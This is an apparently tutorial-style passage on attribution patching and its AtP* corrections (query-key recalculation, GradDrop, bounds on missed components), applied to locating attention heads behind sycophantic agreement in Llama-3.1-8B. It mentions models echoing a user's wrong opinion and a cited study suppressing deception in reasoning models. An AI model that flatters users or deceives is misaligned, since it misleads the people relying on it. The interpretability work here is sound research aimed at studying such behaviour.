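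The two scores can also differ in size. Suppose the gradient of the head in the worked example is (0.3, −0.5, 0.3) in the plain run. The reverse score is then −0.57, so corrupting the head should produce only 9% of the opinion's effect, while restoring it should undo 25%. The gradient may differ between the runs because the model responds nonlinearly to this head, or because the rest of the network is in a different state. Exact patching can also give different results in the two directions, so a mismatch is not necessarily an error in the estimate.

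Calculating both scores takes one more backward pass per pair, which brings the total to 1,200 forward-pass equivalents for 200 pairs. This is little enough compute to do routinely. Combining the change for one direction with the gradient for the other is a mistake. The code will still produce a plausible ranking, but the scores won't estimate the intended patch's effect using the gradient at the point where the patch starts.

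### Signed and absolute averages

The pseudocode adds up signed scores, so opposite effects on different prompts cancel. For example, a head might react to any opinion by promoting the letter B. Restoring the head's plain output then helps the correct answer when the user wrongly says B, but hurts it when B is correct and the user says C. If the head scores +0.4 on 100 questions and −0.4 on another 100, its signed average is zero, although it has an effect on every question.

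Averaging absolute values gives this head a score of 0.4. Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues both take absolute values before averaging, the latter specifically to reduce cancellation. The drawback is that variation between questions also raises a head's score. For example, if a head's effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.3, its absolute average is about 0.26. A head with the same spread and a mean of zero gets 0.24. Given enough questions, the signed averages would be close to 0.12 and zero, which separates the two heads much more clearly.

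Signed averages are better for finding heads that systematically promote the user's answer, and they match the exact scores of Chen and colleagues. Also saving the absolute average takes no extra effort and helps identify heads that need a closer look. If a head has a low signed average but a high absolute one, its effect may depend on the letter, the subject or the wording, which the scores for individual questions can reveal. Neither average helps much with a head that matters on only a few prompts. Kramár and colleagues saw this in a name-prediction task, where some components responded only to a particular name.

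### Memory and numerical precision

Head outputs take up little memory if the experimenter saves them before applying the output matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, each head then has 128 numbers per token instead of 4,096. With 16-bit numbers, the outputs of all 1,024 heads on a 200-token prompt take up about 52 MB, compared with 1.7 GB after the matrix. The attribution scores are the same either way because the matrix is linear.

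The backward pass needs far more memory, since it uses intermediate values from every layer. Two settings make a large difference:

- **Freeze the weights.** Attribution patching needs gradients for activations only. Gradients for the eight billion weights would take another 16 GB at 16 bits. Leaving them out also roughly halves the arithmetic of the backward pass, which brings the cost for 200 pairs down from 800 to about 600 forward-pass equivalents.
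- **Recompute intermediate values.** The software can save only the input to each layer and rebuild the rest during the backward pass. This adds about one forward pass per pair.

Low precision introduces rounding errors into the difference between activations. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so an activation that rises from 1.00 to 1.01 appears to rise by only 0.0078, an error of more than a fifth. Subtracting and summing in 32 bits prevents further rounding but can't recover digits lost in the forward pass. These errors mostly average out over many entries and prompts, so they are more likely to reorder weak heads than strong ones. In float16, another 16-bit format, very small gradients can also become zero. Multiplying the logit difference by 1,000 before the backward pass and dividing the scores by 1,000 afterwards prevents most of this.

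Exact patching also has precision problems. Neighbouring bfloat16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a patch that changes a logit in that range by 0.05 might appear to do nothing, which would make an accurate gradient estimate look wrong. Calculating the final logits in 32 bits reduces the problem.

### Checking a few heads exactly

A partial patch is a good test of the code. Instead of inserting $z_{\text{plain}}$, the experimenter moves the head's output 1% of the way there:

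$$z_{\text{test}} = z_{\text{opinion}} + 0.01\,(z_{\text{plain}} - z_{\text{opinion}})$$

A tangent is accurate over such a short distance, so the 1% patch should change the logit difference by about 1% of the score, or 0.0155 in the worked example. The test needs 32-bit arithmetic because lower precision could round away a change this small. If the result is clearly wrong, the likely causes are a misplaced token, the wrong gradient or a reversed sign. If the 1% patch agrees with the score but the full patch doesn't, the code is probably right and the model is responding nonlinearly.

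The next step is to patch the top heads in full, in order of absolute score so that strongly negative heads are included. Kramár and colleagues call this verification. For the top 50 heads and 200 pairs, it takes 10,000 patched passes. With the 800 passes used for the estimate, the total is about a nineteenth of the exact sweep. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) used a similar method to study deception in reasoning models. It used attribution patching to select fewer than 10% of the heads, then showed that patching them together suppressed deception, even in scenarios not used in the selection. This confirms the group's influence, but each head must be patched separately to rank them individually.

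Verifying only the top 50 heads will miss any important heads ranked lower. Patching a random 50 of the other 974 is a weak safeguard, because if the estimate had missed five important heads, the sample would include at least one of them only about 23% of the time. Patching all 974 on ten pairs each would take roughly the same compute, but with so few pairs, only very large effects would stand out from the noise.

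## Where the linear estimate goes wrong

An important head can miss the shortlist because its attribution score is a linear estimate of the effect of patching it, and the real effect may not be linear. Nanda lists five nonlinear steps in a transformer: the softmax that sets the attention weights, the multiplication of those weights by the values, the activation functions of the MLP neurons, layer normalisation and the final softmax. Measuring the logit difference avoids the final softmax. Each of the other four can make a score wrong, and the errors that harm a shortlist most are those that make a large effect look close to zero.

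### Saturated attention

An attention weight is saturated when it is so close to 0 or 1 that a small change in the underlying score barely moves it. Suppose that in the opinion run, a late head at the final token gives the user's "(B)" a score of 6, against 0 for the rest of the prompt. (If the rest consists of several tokens, 0 is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentiated scores.) As long as the other scores stay fixed, softmax reduces to a sigmoid, as Kramár and colleagues point out, so the weight $w$ on "(B)" depends on its score $s$ as follows:

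$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad \frac{dw}{ds} = w(1-w)$$

At a score of 6, the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is 0.0025. Replacing the head's query with the one from the plain run lowers the score by 8. The weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.878, but the gradient-based estimate is −0.020. Inserting the query in stages shows why the estimate is too small.

| Share of the patch | Score | Weight | Exact change | Estimated change |
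|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 0.998 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.982 | −0.016 | −0.005 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.881 | −0.117 | −0.010 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.500 | −0.498 | −0.015 |
| 100% | −2 | 0.119 | −0.878 | −0.020 |

The weight hardly moves at first and then drops steeply, and the gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect that drop. If each unit of weight on "(B)" lowers the logit difference by 2, and the gap between the runs is 5, the query patch has an exact effect of 0.35 but a score of 0.008. An experimenter who ranked queries by score would discard it.

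The error depends on the starting point. For a move from −2 to 6, the slope at the start is 0.105 and the estimate is +0.84, close to the exact +0.878. For a move from 0 to 6, the slope at the start is at its maximum and the estimate is +1.5, which is three times the exact change and more than any attention weight could rise. Overestimates like this produce only false positives.

Scoring a head's output avoids the error from approximating the head's own softmax linearly. Both forward passes compute that softmax exactly, so the difference between the stored outputs includes the real shift in attention, and only the response of later layers is estimated. Scoring a query or key requires a linear approximation of the softmax too, because queries and keys are inputs to it.

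Saturation in a later head can still distort the estimate for an earlier head's output. Suppose an early head writes the user's opinion into the residual stream at the final token, and the late head's query reads it there. Patching the early head's output then lowers the late head's attention score from 6 to −2, as before. Through this route, the early head raises the logit difference by 1.76, but the estimate is only 0.04. If the early head adds another 0.6 through routes where the gradient is accurate, its total effect is 2.36 and its estimate is 0.64. The estimate misses almost three quarters of the effect, though the head may still make the shortlist. Heads that carry an opinion forward for other heads to use are more prone to this error than heads that write the answer directly.

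Kramár and colleagues found signs of saturation in Pythia-12B. They compared the exact and estimated ranks of components on one pair of prompts, which require the model to name the country that Barcelona or Beijing is in. Many of the components that the estimate ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches changed an attention weight considerably. Nanda had earlier found good estimates for queries and keys in GPT-2 Small. The failure therefore depends on the model and on whether the two prompts move attention weights from one extreme to the other.

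An experimenter can check query scores for this problem by recalculating each head's attention weights with the query from the plain run and the keys from the opinion run. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than one forward pass. If a weight starts near 0 or 1 and moves a long way, the query score is unreliable. AtP*, the corrected method that Kramár and colleagues propose, uses these recalculated weights in the score itself. Scores for the outputs of earlier heads may be unreliable when a later head's attention is saturated in the opinion run but more evenly spread in the plain run.

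### Nonlinear MLPs

MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B use the SiLU activation function, which multiplies its input $z$ by the sigmoid of $z$. The result is close to 0 when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, with a bend in between. Activation curvature is the second derivative of this function, the rate at which its slope changes. It is largest around the bend and close to zero far from it.

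When a patch moves a neuron's input $z$ across the bend in its activation function, the gradient estimate can have both the wrong size and the wrong sign. If $z$ rises from −5 to 2, the output of SiLU rises from −0.03 to 1.76, a change of +1.80. The slope at −5 is −0.027, so the gradient estimate is −0.19. Low curvature at the starting point doesn't prevent this error, because the patch ends where the slope is different. Scoring the neuron after its activation function keeps the error out of the neuron's own score, but the score of an earlier head that feeds the neuron still depends on the gradient through the bend.

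Llama's MLP layers are also gated. Each neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, a gate (which has passed through SiLU) and a value (unrelated to the values in attention), and multiplies them. When a patch to an earlier head moves the gate and value from (1, 1) to (2, 3), their product rises from 1 to 6, a change of 5. The gradient measures the effect of changing each number with the other held at 1, so the linear estimate is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. It omits the product of the two changes, 1 × 2 = 2.

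| Start (gate, value) | End (gate, value) | Exact change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | +5 | +3 |
| (2, 3) | (1, 1) | −5 | −7 |
| (0, 0) | (2, 3) | +6 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | (0, 0) | −6 | −12 |

A neuron that is off in the opinion run and on in the plain run can produce a false negative even without saturation. When the patch instead switches the neuron off, the estimate is twice the real effect. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes this doubling and replaces the gradient at gates with a rule that prevents it. The linear estimate is exact when the patch changes only the gate or only the value. It has the same weakness with attention, since an earlier head may change both where a later head attends and what it copies from there.

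Comparing a component's scores in the two patching directions can help reveal errors in the linear estimate. For the first pair in the table, the scores are 3 and 7 in magnitude, while the exact effect is 5. For a pure product, their average is always exact. Real scores don't follow this pattern exactly, partly because the gate is itself nonlinear, but a large mismatch between the two directions is still a good reason to patch the component exactly.

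Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution scores with exact effects for entire MLP layers, using 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the scores had practically no linear relationship with the effects. This kind of correlation is sensitive to extreme values, so one badly estimated layer could account for much of the result. Even so, the finding is a strong reason to patch whole layers exactly, which takes few passes anyway. The researchers' replacement for the gradient improved the estimates less for attention outputs than for MLP outputs.

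### Effects that cancel

A head can affect the answer both directly and through later heads, and these effects can have opposite signs. For example, restoring a head's plain output might raise the logit difference by 2.0 directly and lower it by 1.5 through later heads, for a total effect of +0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a third, putting it at −2.0, the two effects cancel and the head scores zero.

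Such opposites are likely because heads can compensate for one another. Nanda describes backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which take over when an experimenter disables the heads that normally supply the name. Models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, seem to have fewer backup heads. A sycophantic model might contain something similar. When a patch removes one head's support for the user's letter, a later head that had been suppressing that letter may suppress it less, which undoes part of the gain.

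Kramár and colleagues measured the risk of cancellation by dividing the size of a component's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The ratio is 4 in the example above. Among the neurons in Pythia-12B that had any direct effect, the median was 0.77. Of the three worst false negatives that their correction for cancellation fixed, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. At 12.2, if the direct and total effects have the same sign, overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 9% brings the score to zero. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

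Using many prompts reduces this cancellation, because the balance between the two effects shifts from one question to the next and a head's score is unlikely to be near zero on all of them. Taking absolute values before averaging over prompts doesn't help, because the cancellation happens within the score for a single prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation was sensitive to which pair of prompts was used, and that correcting for it helped less when they averaged over a set. It should therefore be a smaller concern than saturation for a ranking based on 200 questions, unless the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is wrong in the same way every time.

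The direct effect is easy to calculate for every head at the final token. The experimenter takes the dot product of the change in the head's contribution to the residual stream and the direction that raises the correct letter's logit relative to the user's, after adjusting for the final normalisation. A head with a large direct effect and an attribution score near zero is worth patching exactly. This check cannot find heads at earlier positions, because their outputs don't directly affect the logits at the final token.

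### Layer normalisation and large patches

Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each block, so essentially only its direction affects the block's output. Lengthening the vector without turning it has no effect, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. The gradient in perpendicular directions is the same as if the length were constant.

For example, a stream with only two entries might start at (10, 0). Normalisation scales it to length 1, and the output is the first entry minus the second.

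- **Adding one head's change.** The head adds (0, 1), so the stream becomes (10, 1), which scales to (0.995, 0.100). The output falls from 1 to 0.896, a change of −0.104. The gradient predicts −0.100.
- **Replacing the whole stream.** The new stream is (0, 10), which scales to (0, 1). The output falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2. The gradient predicts −1.

Replacing the stream means removing the old vector and inserting the new one. The gradient is zero along the old vector's direction, so removing that vector contributes nothing to the estimate. Holding the length constant in the backward pass, as Nanda suggests, would give the correct −2 in this case.

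For a replacement after the last layer, the size of the error follows from the angle between the two streams. If they have the same length and cosine similarity $c$ (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones), the estimated change in the logit difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{plain}} - c\,\Delta_{\text{opinion}}$$

With logit differences of +3 and −2, the exact change is 5. The estimate is 4.8 when $c$ is 0.9, 4 when it is 0.5 and 3 when it is 0. The error is small when the two streams are similar, as they may well be at the final token if the prompts share a question and end in the same words. When the whole stream is patched in an earlier layer, the change also passes through every remaining softmax and MLP, where it can alter many queries, gates and values together. Patching a single head disturbs these steps less, because a head usually supplies only a small part of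 the stream.

Nanda saw this difference in his first comparisons, which used the same recipient-naming task in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were good for head outputs and most layer outputs, but bad for the first MLP layer and the residual stream, although the broad pattern in the residual stream was still recognisable. He believes the first MLP layer works as an extension of the token embedding, where values are more like separate codes than points on a continuous scale. He had expected almost perfect estimates for the residual stream near the final layer, since little computation remains there, and attributed the poor results to normalisation. He tested only one small model on one task, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later found across eight models that a better estimate helped most for residual streams and MLP outputs.

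The linear estimate may be unreliable when the patched change is large compared with the residual stream it enters. Comparing the lengths of the two vectors takes no further passes. For whole residual streams, exact patching at the final token takes so little compute that the estimate is unnecessary.

### Local and downstream curvature

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) investigated whether these errors arise at the patched component or in the network after it. They tested GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Llama models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The models had to name the recipient of an object, complete a fact, or give the end year of a war that started in a stated year. Zhang and Wang usually measured the log-probability of the correct token.

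Their analysis adds one term to the Taylor expansion. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to that activation, then

$$\text{exact effect} - \text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

For the gated neuron's move from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the new term adds exactly the 2 that the linear estimate missed. For the saturated attention weight, it adds only −0.08 of the missing −0.86, because the curve is nearly straight as well as nearly flat at the starting point. The term therefore captures moderate bends well but can miss most of the change over a long move out of saturation.

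Zhang and Wang then compared two kinds of curvature at an MLP neuron's pre-activation value $z$. Local curvature is the second derivative of the activation function alone, $f''(z)$. Network curvature is the second derivative of the output measure with respect to $z$, so it includes every step from the neuron to the answer. Across three model families, network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from how the downstream network responds.

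The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion for the neurons themselves. If $a = f(z)$ is the neuron's output and $m$ the output measure, the chain rule splits network curvature into two parts:

$$\frac{d^2m}{dz^2} = \frac{dm}{da}\,f''(z) + \frac{d^2m}{da^2}\,f'(z)^2$$

Network curvature includes the neuron's local curvature, $f''(z)$, multiplied by $dm/da$, the influence of the neuron's output on the answer. This influence varies between neurons, so two neurons with the same $f''(z)$ can have very different network curvatures even if everything after them is linear. The local correction that Zhang and Wang describe, $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$, lacks this factor, so it would be on the wrong scale regardless of what caused the error.

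Their measurements suggest that the error of attribution patching depends heavily on the activation function. The table gives the median relative error for different kinds of activation.

| Scored activation | Median error | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head outputs | 4–7% | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B |
| Neurons after the activation function | 4–6% | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B |
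| Neurons before the activation function | 33–35% | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B |
| Residual stream | 42–45% | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M |
| Whole MLP layer output | 46% | Qwen2.5-1.5B |

Most of the linear estimate's error for neurons before the activation function must come from the function itself. The error is about 35% for neurons before the function and about 5% for neurons after it, even though both share the same downstream network. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, where only the final normalisation stands between a neuron's output and the logit difference, the error for neurons before the function was still 39%.

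The diagnosis holds for attention heads. A head's output enters the residual stream through a linear matrix, so all the curvature lies in later layers. The median error of 4–7% makes the linear estimate for heads look more reliable than it is, since most heads have little effect on the answer. Zhang and Wang separately averaged the error over the five heads with the largest exact effects, and expressed it as a share of the range of exact effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, this error was 20% when the model had to name a recipient and 53% when it had to complete a fact. The factual prompts differed by one randomly chosen token, which is a cruder change than an added opinion, so the 53% figure may not apply to sycophancy.

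Such errors can keep an important head off a shortlist. One head in GPT-2 Small detects that a name has occurred twice, and later heads use this to decide which name to attend to. Its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a shortlist of 20 heads would have left it out. A head that passes on a user's opinion would be in a similar position, several steps before the answer.

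A repair confined to the patched component cannot improve the estimate for a head like this, because the head's output has no local nonlinearity to correct. Such repairs work where a nonlinearity directly follows the patch. Scoring neurons after their activation function avoids one such nonlinearity, and recalculating the softmax accounts for another when the patch changes a query or key. In AtP*, only the treatment of queries and keys is local, although Zhang and Wang class the whole method as a local repair. Its correction for cancellation, as Kramár and colleagues define it, changes the gradients that come back from later layers. More accurate scores for head outputs require information about how those layers respond, from second derivatives or from gradients taken partway through the patch.

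## AtP*: corrections for saturated attention and cancelling effects

AtP* adds two corrections to attribution patching. The query-key correction recalculates attention weights exactly when a patch replaces a query or key, so a saturated softmax no longer hides the effect. GradDrop repeats the backward pass with a different layer held fixed each time, so opposite effects no longer cancel in every estimate. Kramár and colleagues proposed both in 2024, along with a statistical test for important components that the scores still miss. They mainly patched into the plain run, but the formulas below are for patches into the opinion run.

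### Recalculating the attention weights

Attribution patching uses a tangent for everything after the query. The query-key correction runs the next step, the softmax, exactly and uses the tangent only for the rest. For a head's query at the final token, the corrected score is

$$w_{\text{patch}} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{K_{\text{opinion}}\,q_{\text{plain}}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad s_Q = (w_{\text{patch}} - w_{\text{opinion}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial w}\right|_{\text{opinion}}$$

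Here $q_{\text{plain}}$ is the query from the plain run, $K_{\text{opinion}}$ holds the keys from the opinion run, and $w$ is the head's list of attention weights.

In the earlier example of saturated attention, recalculating the weight on the user's "(B)" gives a change of −0.878 instead of −0.020, which raises the normalised score from 0.008 to 0.35. The corrected score matches the exact effect because the example treats everything after the attention weights as linear. In a real model, the later layers would still cause some error.

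The corrected query score is closely related to the score for a head's output. Let $z$ be the head's weighted sum of values. The gradient for each attention weight is the dot product of that position's value with the gradient for $z$, so the formula becomes

$$s_Q = (z_{\text{patch}} - z_{\text{opinion}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\right|_{\text{opinion}}$$

where $z_{\text{patch}}$ is the output the head would produce with only its query replaced. The correction therefore makes query scores as reliable as output scores, which already use exact attention weights. An experimenter who ranks heads only by their outputs gains nothing from it. It helps with the follow-up question of whether a head's output changed because the head attended to different tokens.

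Keys are harder because replacing one changes how every query at that position or later attends to it. Let $\Delta_t w_i$ be the change in the weights of query $i$ when the key at position $t$ takes its plain value. The corrected key score is

$$s_{K,t} = \sum_{i \geq t} \Delta_t w_i \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial w_i}\right|_{\text{opinion}}$$

For a prompt of $T$ tokens, recalculating every softmax separately would take on the order of $T^3$ operations per head. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to $T^2$, or from about 8 million to 40,000 for 200 tokens. Their shortcut relies on two facts about softmax. When only the score $a_t$ changes, the log-odds of the weight at $t$ change by the same amount:

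$$\ln\frac{w'_t}{1-w'_t} = \ln\frac{w_t}{1-w_t} + \Delta a_t$$

The other weights keep their proportions to one another, so the new weight at $t$ determines the rest. For example, if a key patch lowered the score of "(B)" from 6 to −2, the weight on "(B)" would again fall to 0.119, and the remaining 0.881 would go to the rest of the prompt.

The query and key corrections together take less compute than two forward passes per prompt pair. But the key correction can score the tokens of an added opinion only if the plain prompt contains a neutral sentence of the same length.

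### GradDrop

In the earlier example of cancellation, the gradient put a head's direct effect at +2.0 and its indirect effect at −2.0, so the head scored zero despite a true effect of +0.5. GradDrop breaks up this sum by setting the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero. This is equivalent to holding that layer's output at its original value. If $s_\ell$ is the score with layer $\ell$ dropped and the model has $L$ layers, the combined score for one prompt pair is

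$$c_{\text{GD}} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |s_\ell|$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the component's own layer removes its whole effect, which makes that term zero. A component with only a direct effect therefore keeps its usual absolute score.

Suppose the model has 32 layers, and the later heads that counteract this head are in two of them, each contributing −1.0 to the estimate.

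| Dropped layer | Number of layers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The head's own layer | 1 | 0 |
| A layer with opposing heads | 2 | 2.0 − 1.0 = +1.0 |
| Any other layer | 29 | 0 |

The absolute scores add up to 2.0, so the combined score is 2.0 / 31 = 0.065. The head's score is no longer zero, but it is only about an eighth of the head's true effect. That might be enough to stand out among hundreds of thousands of neurons with almost no effect, but perhaps not among 1,024 heads. Saving the 32 separate scores is more informative, because the jump from 0 to 1.0 shows the cancellation and which layers are involved.

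GradDrop changes most other scores less. If a component's effect passes through only four later layers, dropping any other layer except the component's own doesn't change the score, so the combined score is at least 27/31, or 87%, of the usual absolute score. It can be higher when different routes have opposing effects, though Kramár and colleagues think a score more than three times the usual one is unlikely.

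The combined score has no sign, so it cannot show whether a head favors the correct answer or the user's. It can also be high for a head whose exact effect is small because later heads compensate for the patch. Exact patching would remove this head from the shortlist as a false positive, though an experimenter looking for backup heads might want to keep it.

GradDrop takes $L$ extra backward passes per prompt pair, all from the same forward pass. Dropping a layer doesn't affect the gradients in later layers, so reusing those gradients reduces the work to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$ passes. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means 16.5 passes instead of 32.

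### Bounding the effect of missed components

Neither correction guarantees a complete shortlist. Kramár and colleagues therefore estimate how large the effect of a missed component could be:

1. Set aside the components with the highest AtP* scores, which the experimenter will patch individually.
2. Draw a random subset of the others, including each with a small probability $p$. Patch the whole subset at once on a randomly chosen prompt pair and record the effect. Repeat this many times.
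3. For each component, take the average effect of the subsets that contain it and subtract the average effect of those that don't. The difference estimates the component's own effect.
4. Find the smallest threshold $\theta$ for which the data rule out an effect of $\theta$ or more for every remaining component.

The last step uses a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. The null hypothesis is that an important component remains, and the data must reject it for every remaining component. This makes the test stricter as the number of components grows, so it needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons. At a 99% confidence level, the procedure gives a valid limit at least 99% of the time if its assumptions hold, but this is not the probability that a particular shortlist is complete.

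The main assumption is additivity: the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of its members' individual effects. If pairs of components interact, each component's estimate is biased by $p$ times its total interaction with the others. At $p = 0.03$, one of the two values that Kramár and colleagues tried, a total interaction of 0.5 would shift the estimate by 0.015. Two heads that redundantly carry the user's opinion violate additivity, but only 3% of the subsets that contain one would also contain the other.

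The t-test also assumes that the subset effects are approximately normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found this mostly true on inspection. They suggest a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, as a more robust alternative that takes more compute. The t-test also compares signed averages, so opposite effects on different questions cancel out.

The test could work well for the 974 heads that remain after 50 of the 8B model's heads are set aside. With $p = 0.03$ and 10,000 patched passes, each head appears in about 300 subsets. If the normalised effect of a subset has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error for one head is 0.012. Even if none of the 974 heads had an effect, the largest estimate would be about 3.3 standard errors from zero, and the 99% test adds 2.3 more. The upper limit on a missed head's effect would then be about 0.07, low enough to rule out missing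 a head with an effect of 0.12, the average for Chen and colleagues' ten strongest early heads.

### The 2024 experiments

Kramár and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The attention components they tested were the query, key, value and output of each head at each token position. The MLP components were single neurons at each position, scored after the activation function. They measured the model's output by the negative log-probability of the correct next token.

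| Task | Prompt pairs | Components in the cost comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country of Barcelona or Beijing | 1 | Neurons |
| Name the recipient of a drink | 1 | Attention |
| Continue one of two unrelated passages | 1 | Both |
| Name a recipient, using six names | 120 | Attention |
| Choose "a" or "an" before an object | 100 | Neurons |

Even on these short prompts, exhaustive patching takes many passes. Pythia-12B has about 86,000 attention components on the single recipient prompt and about 5.2 million neuron components on the country prompt.

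Attribution patching and AtP* were compared with four searches based on exact patching. The first patched components in random order. The second, subset sampling, ranked components by the averages from step 3 above. The third patched fixed blocks of components, then the members of the strongest blocks. The fourth, a hierarchical search, repeatedly divided blocks into smaller ones.

The comparison measured the compute needed to find the components with the largest exact effects. Each method first ranked the components, then patched them exactly in that order until it had covered the true top $K$. Suppose the ranking takes the equivalent of four forward passes and places the true top three components 1st, 2nd and 40th. Finding all three then takes 44 forward passes, whereas a perfect ranking that took no compute would need 3. A single badly ranked component can therefore account for most of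 the compute. Kramár and colleagues averaged the compute over different values of $K$ on a logarithmic scale with weight $1/K$, which gives the top ten about as much total influence as places 10 to 100. They then divided by the compute needed with the perfect ranking.

Attribution patching needed less compute than all four alternatives, and AtP* improved on it further. Kramár and colleagues plot the compute required across models and values of $K$ rather than giving one overall speed-up. For the attention components on the country prompt, most of the gain came from the query-key correction. GradDrop mainly recovered neurons that the uncorrected scores had ranked far too low. The curves for finding only 90% of the top components showed that the remaining false negatives were a small minority.

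GradDrop also requires a lot of computation before the first exact check. Pythia-12B has 36 layers, so GradDrop adds about 72 forward-pass equivalents if gradients aren't reused. This worsens AtP*'s result on the summary measure, especially when plain attribution patching already ranks the top components well. The advantage of gradient scores over the other searches shrank only slightly on the unrelated passages, which suggests the method doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts.

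On the 120 recipient pairs, AtP* ranked components notably worse when the patches restored the original behaviour instead of disrupting it, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation. Patching plain activations into the opinion run is the same kind of restoration, so AtP* may also rank components less well in work on sycophantic agreement. The experiments assessed rankings, not the accuracy of the scores, so an AtP* score of 0.2 is weak evidence that a patch would recover a fifth of the gap.

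### Later comparisons

Direct tests since 2024 are scarce. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) compared GradDrop rankings of Gemma-2-9B's MLP neurons with those from plain attribution patching. They used 30 groups of prompts per task and three layers with 14,336 neurons each. In the AtP* condition, they patched 256 highly ranked neurons per layer exactly and kept the plain estimates for the rest. The table gives the total absolute error as a share of the total absolute effect, with the running time per layer.

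| Task | Plain estimates only | Plain ranking with exact checks | AtP* ranking with exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a recipient | 1.474%, 0.29 s | 1.292%, 2.61 s | 1.286%, 3.46 s |
| Completing a fact | 1.828%, 0.28 s | 1.725%, 1.29 s | 1.721%, 2.69 s |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.404%, 0.29 s | 0.909%, 1.67 s | 0.898%, 2.62 s |

AtP* had only 0.2% to 1.2% less error than the plain ranking and took 33% to 109% longer. The gain was small even though Zhang and colleagues scored each prompt separately, where GradDrop should help most. Plain ranking with exact checks already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so there were few false negatives to correct. The query-key correction doesn't change neuron scores, so this test can't evaluate it.

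Zhang and Wang excluded AtP* from their main table because it works at a different granularity. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) studies models that choose between several MLP blocks, and its attribution baseline includes neither of AtP*'s corrections. The case for AtP* therefore depends mostly on the original experiments with Pythia.

### What AtP* leaves uncorrected

The query-key correction changes the scores of queries and keys, but not the scores of earlier heads that influence them. In the earlier example, restoring an early head raises the logit difference by 1.76 through a late head's query and by 0.6 through other routes, but attribution patching estimates only 0.64 in total because the late head's attention is saturated. AtP* corrects the late head's query score but leaves the early head's output score at 0.64.

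GradDrop doesn't help here either. If the 0.6 is a direct effect, dropping the late head's layer gives 0.60, dropping the early head's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 30 layers gives 0.64, so the combined score is still 0.64. The problem is that the gradient through the saturated attention is too small, not that effects have cancelled, and removing other gradients cannot increase it.

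An edge version of the correction can fix the estimate for this route. Kramár and colleagues suggest calculating how the early head's output would change the late head's query, recalculating the softmax, and multiplying the change in attention weights by their gradient. In the example, the edge from the early head to the late head's query would score 1.76 instead of 0.04. They leave GradDrop out of this version because opposite effects often show up on separate edges anyway. They calculated how much compute this version needs but did not report how accurate the edge scores are.

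This calculation is manageable for queries at the final token, where scoring the edges between all 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers of Llama-3.1-8B takes roughly a third of the arithmetic of one forward pass on a 200-token prompt. The score covers only the direct route between two heads, so it still misses any effect of the opinion that reaches the second head through an MLP layer. Curvature in later MLP layers also still distorts the scores of head outputs.

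How much saturated attention matters depends on how much of the opinion's effect comes from changes in attention. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of replacing a whole internal state, so changes in attention accounted for little of the net effect. Sycophantic prompts may behave differently, which an experimenter can check by restoring the top heads together, once normally and once with all later attention weights fixed at their opinion-run values. A large difference between the two results would justify scoring the edges into queries.

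### When the extra passes are worthwhile

With 200 prompt pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, the compute for each correction could instead pay for exact checks of more heads.

| Correction | Extra forward-pass equivalents | Heads the same compute could check exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key correction | Up to 400 | 2 |
| GradDrop, reusing gradients | 6,600 | 33 |
| GradDrop, separate backward passes | 12,800 | 64 |

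The query-key correction takes so little compute that anyone who scores queries or keys should use it. GradDrop is harder to justify for ranking heads, because the same compute could instead extend the shortlist for exact checks from 50 heads to at least 83, and cancellation is less of a problem when the scores are averaged over 200 questions. GradDrop is more likely to be worth the compute for neurons, because 33 more exact checks would cover very few of the model's 458,752.

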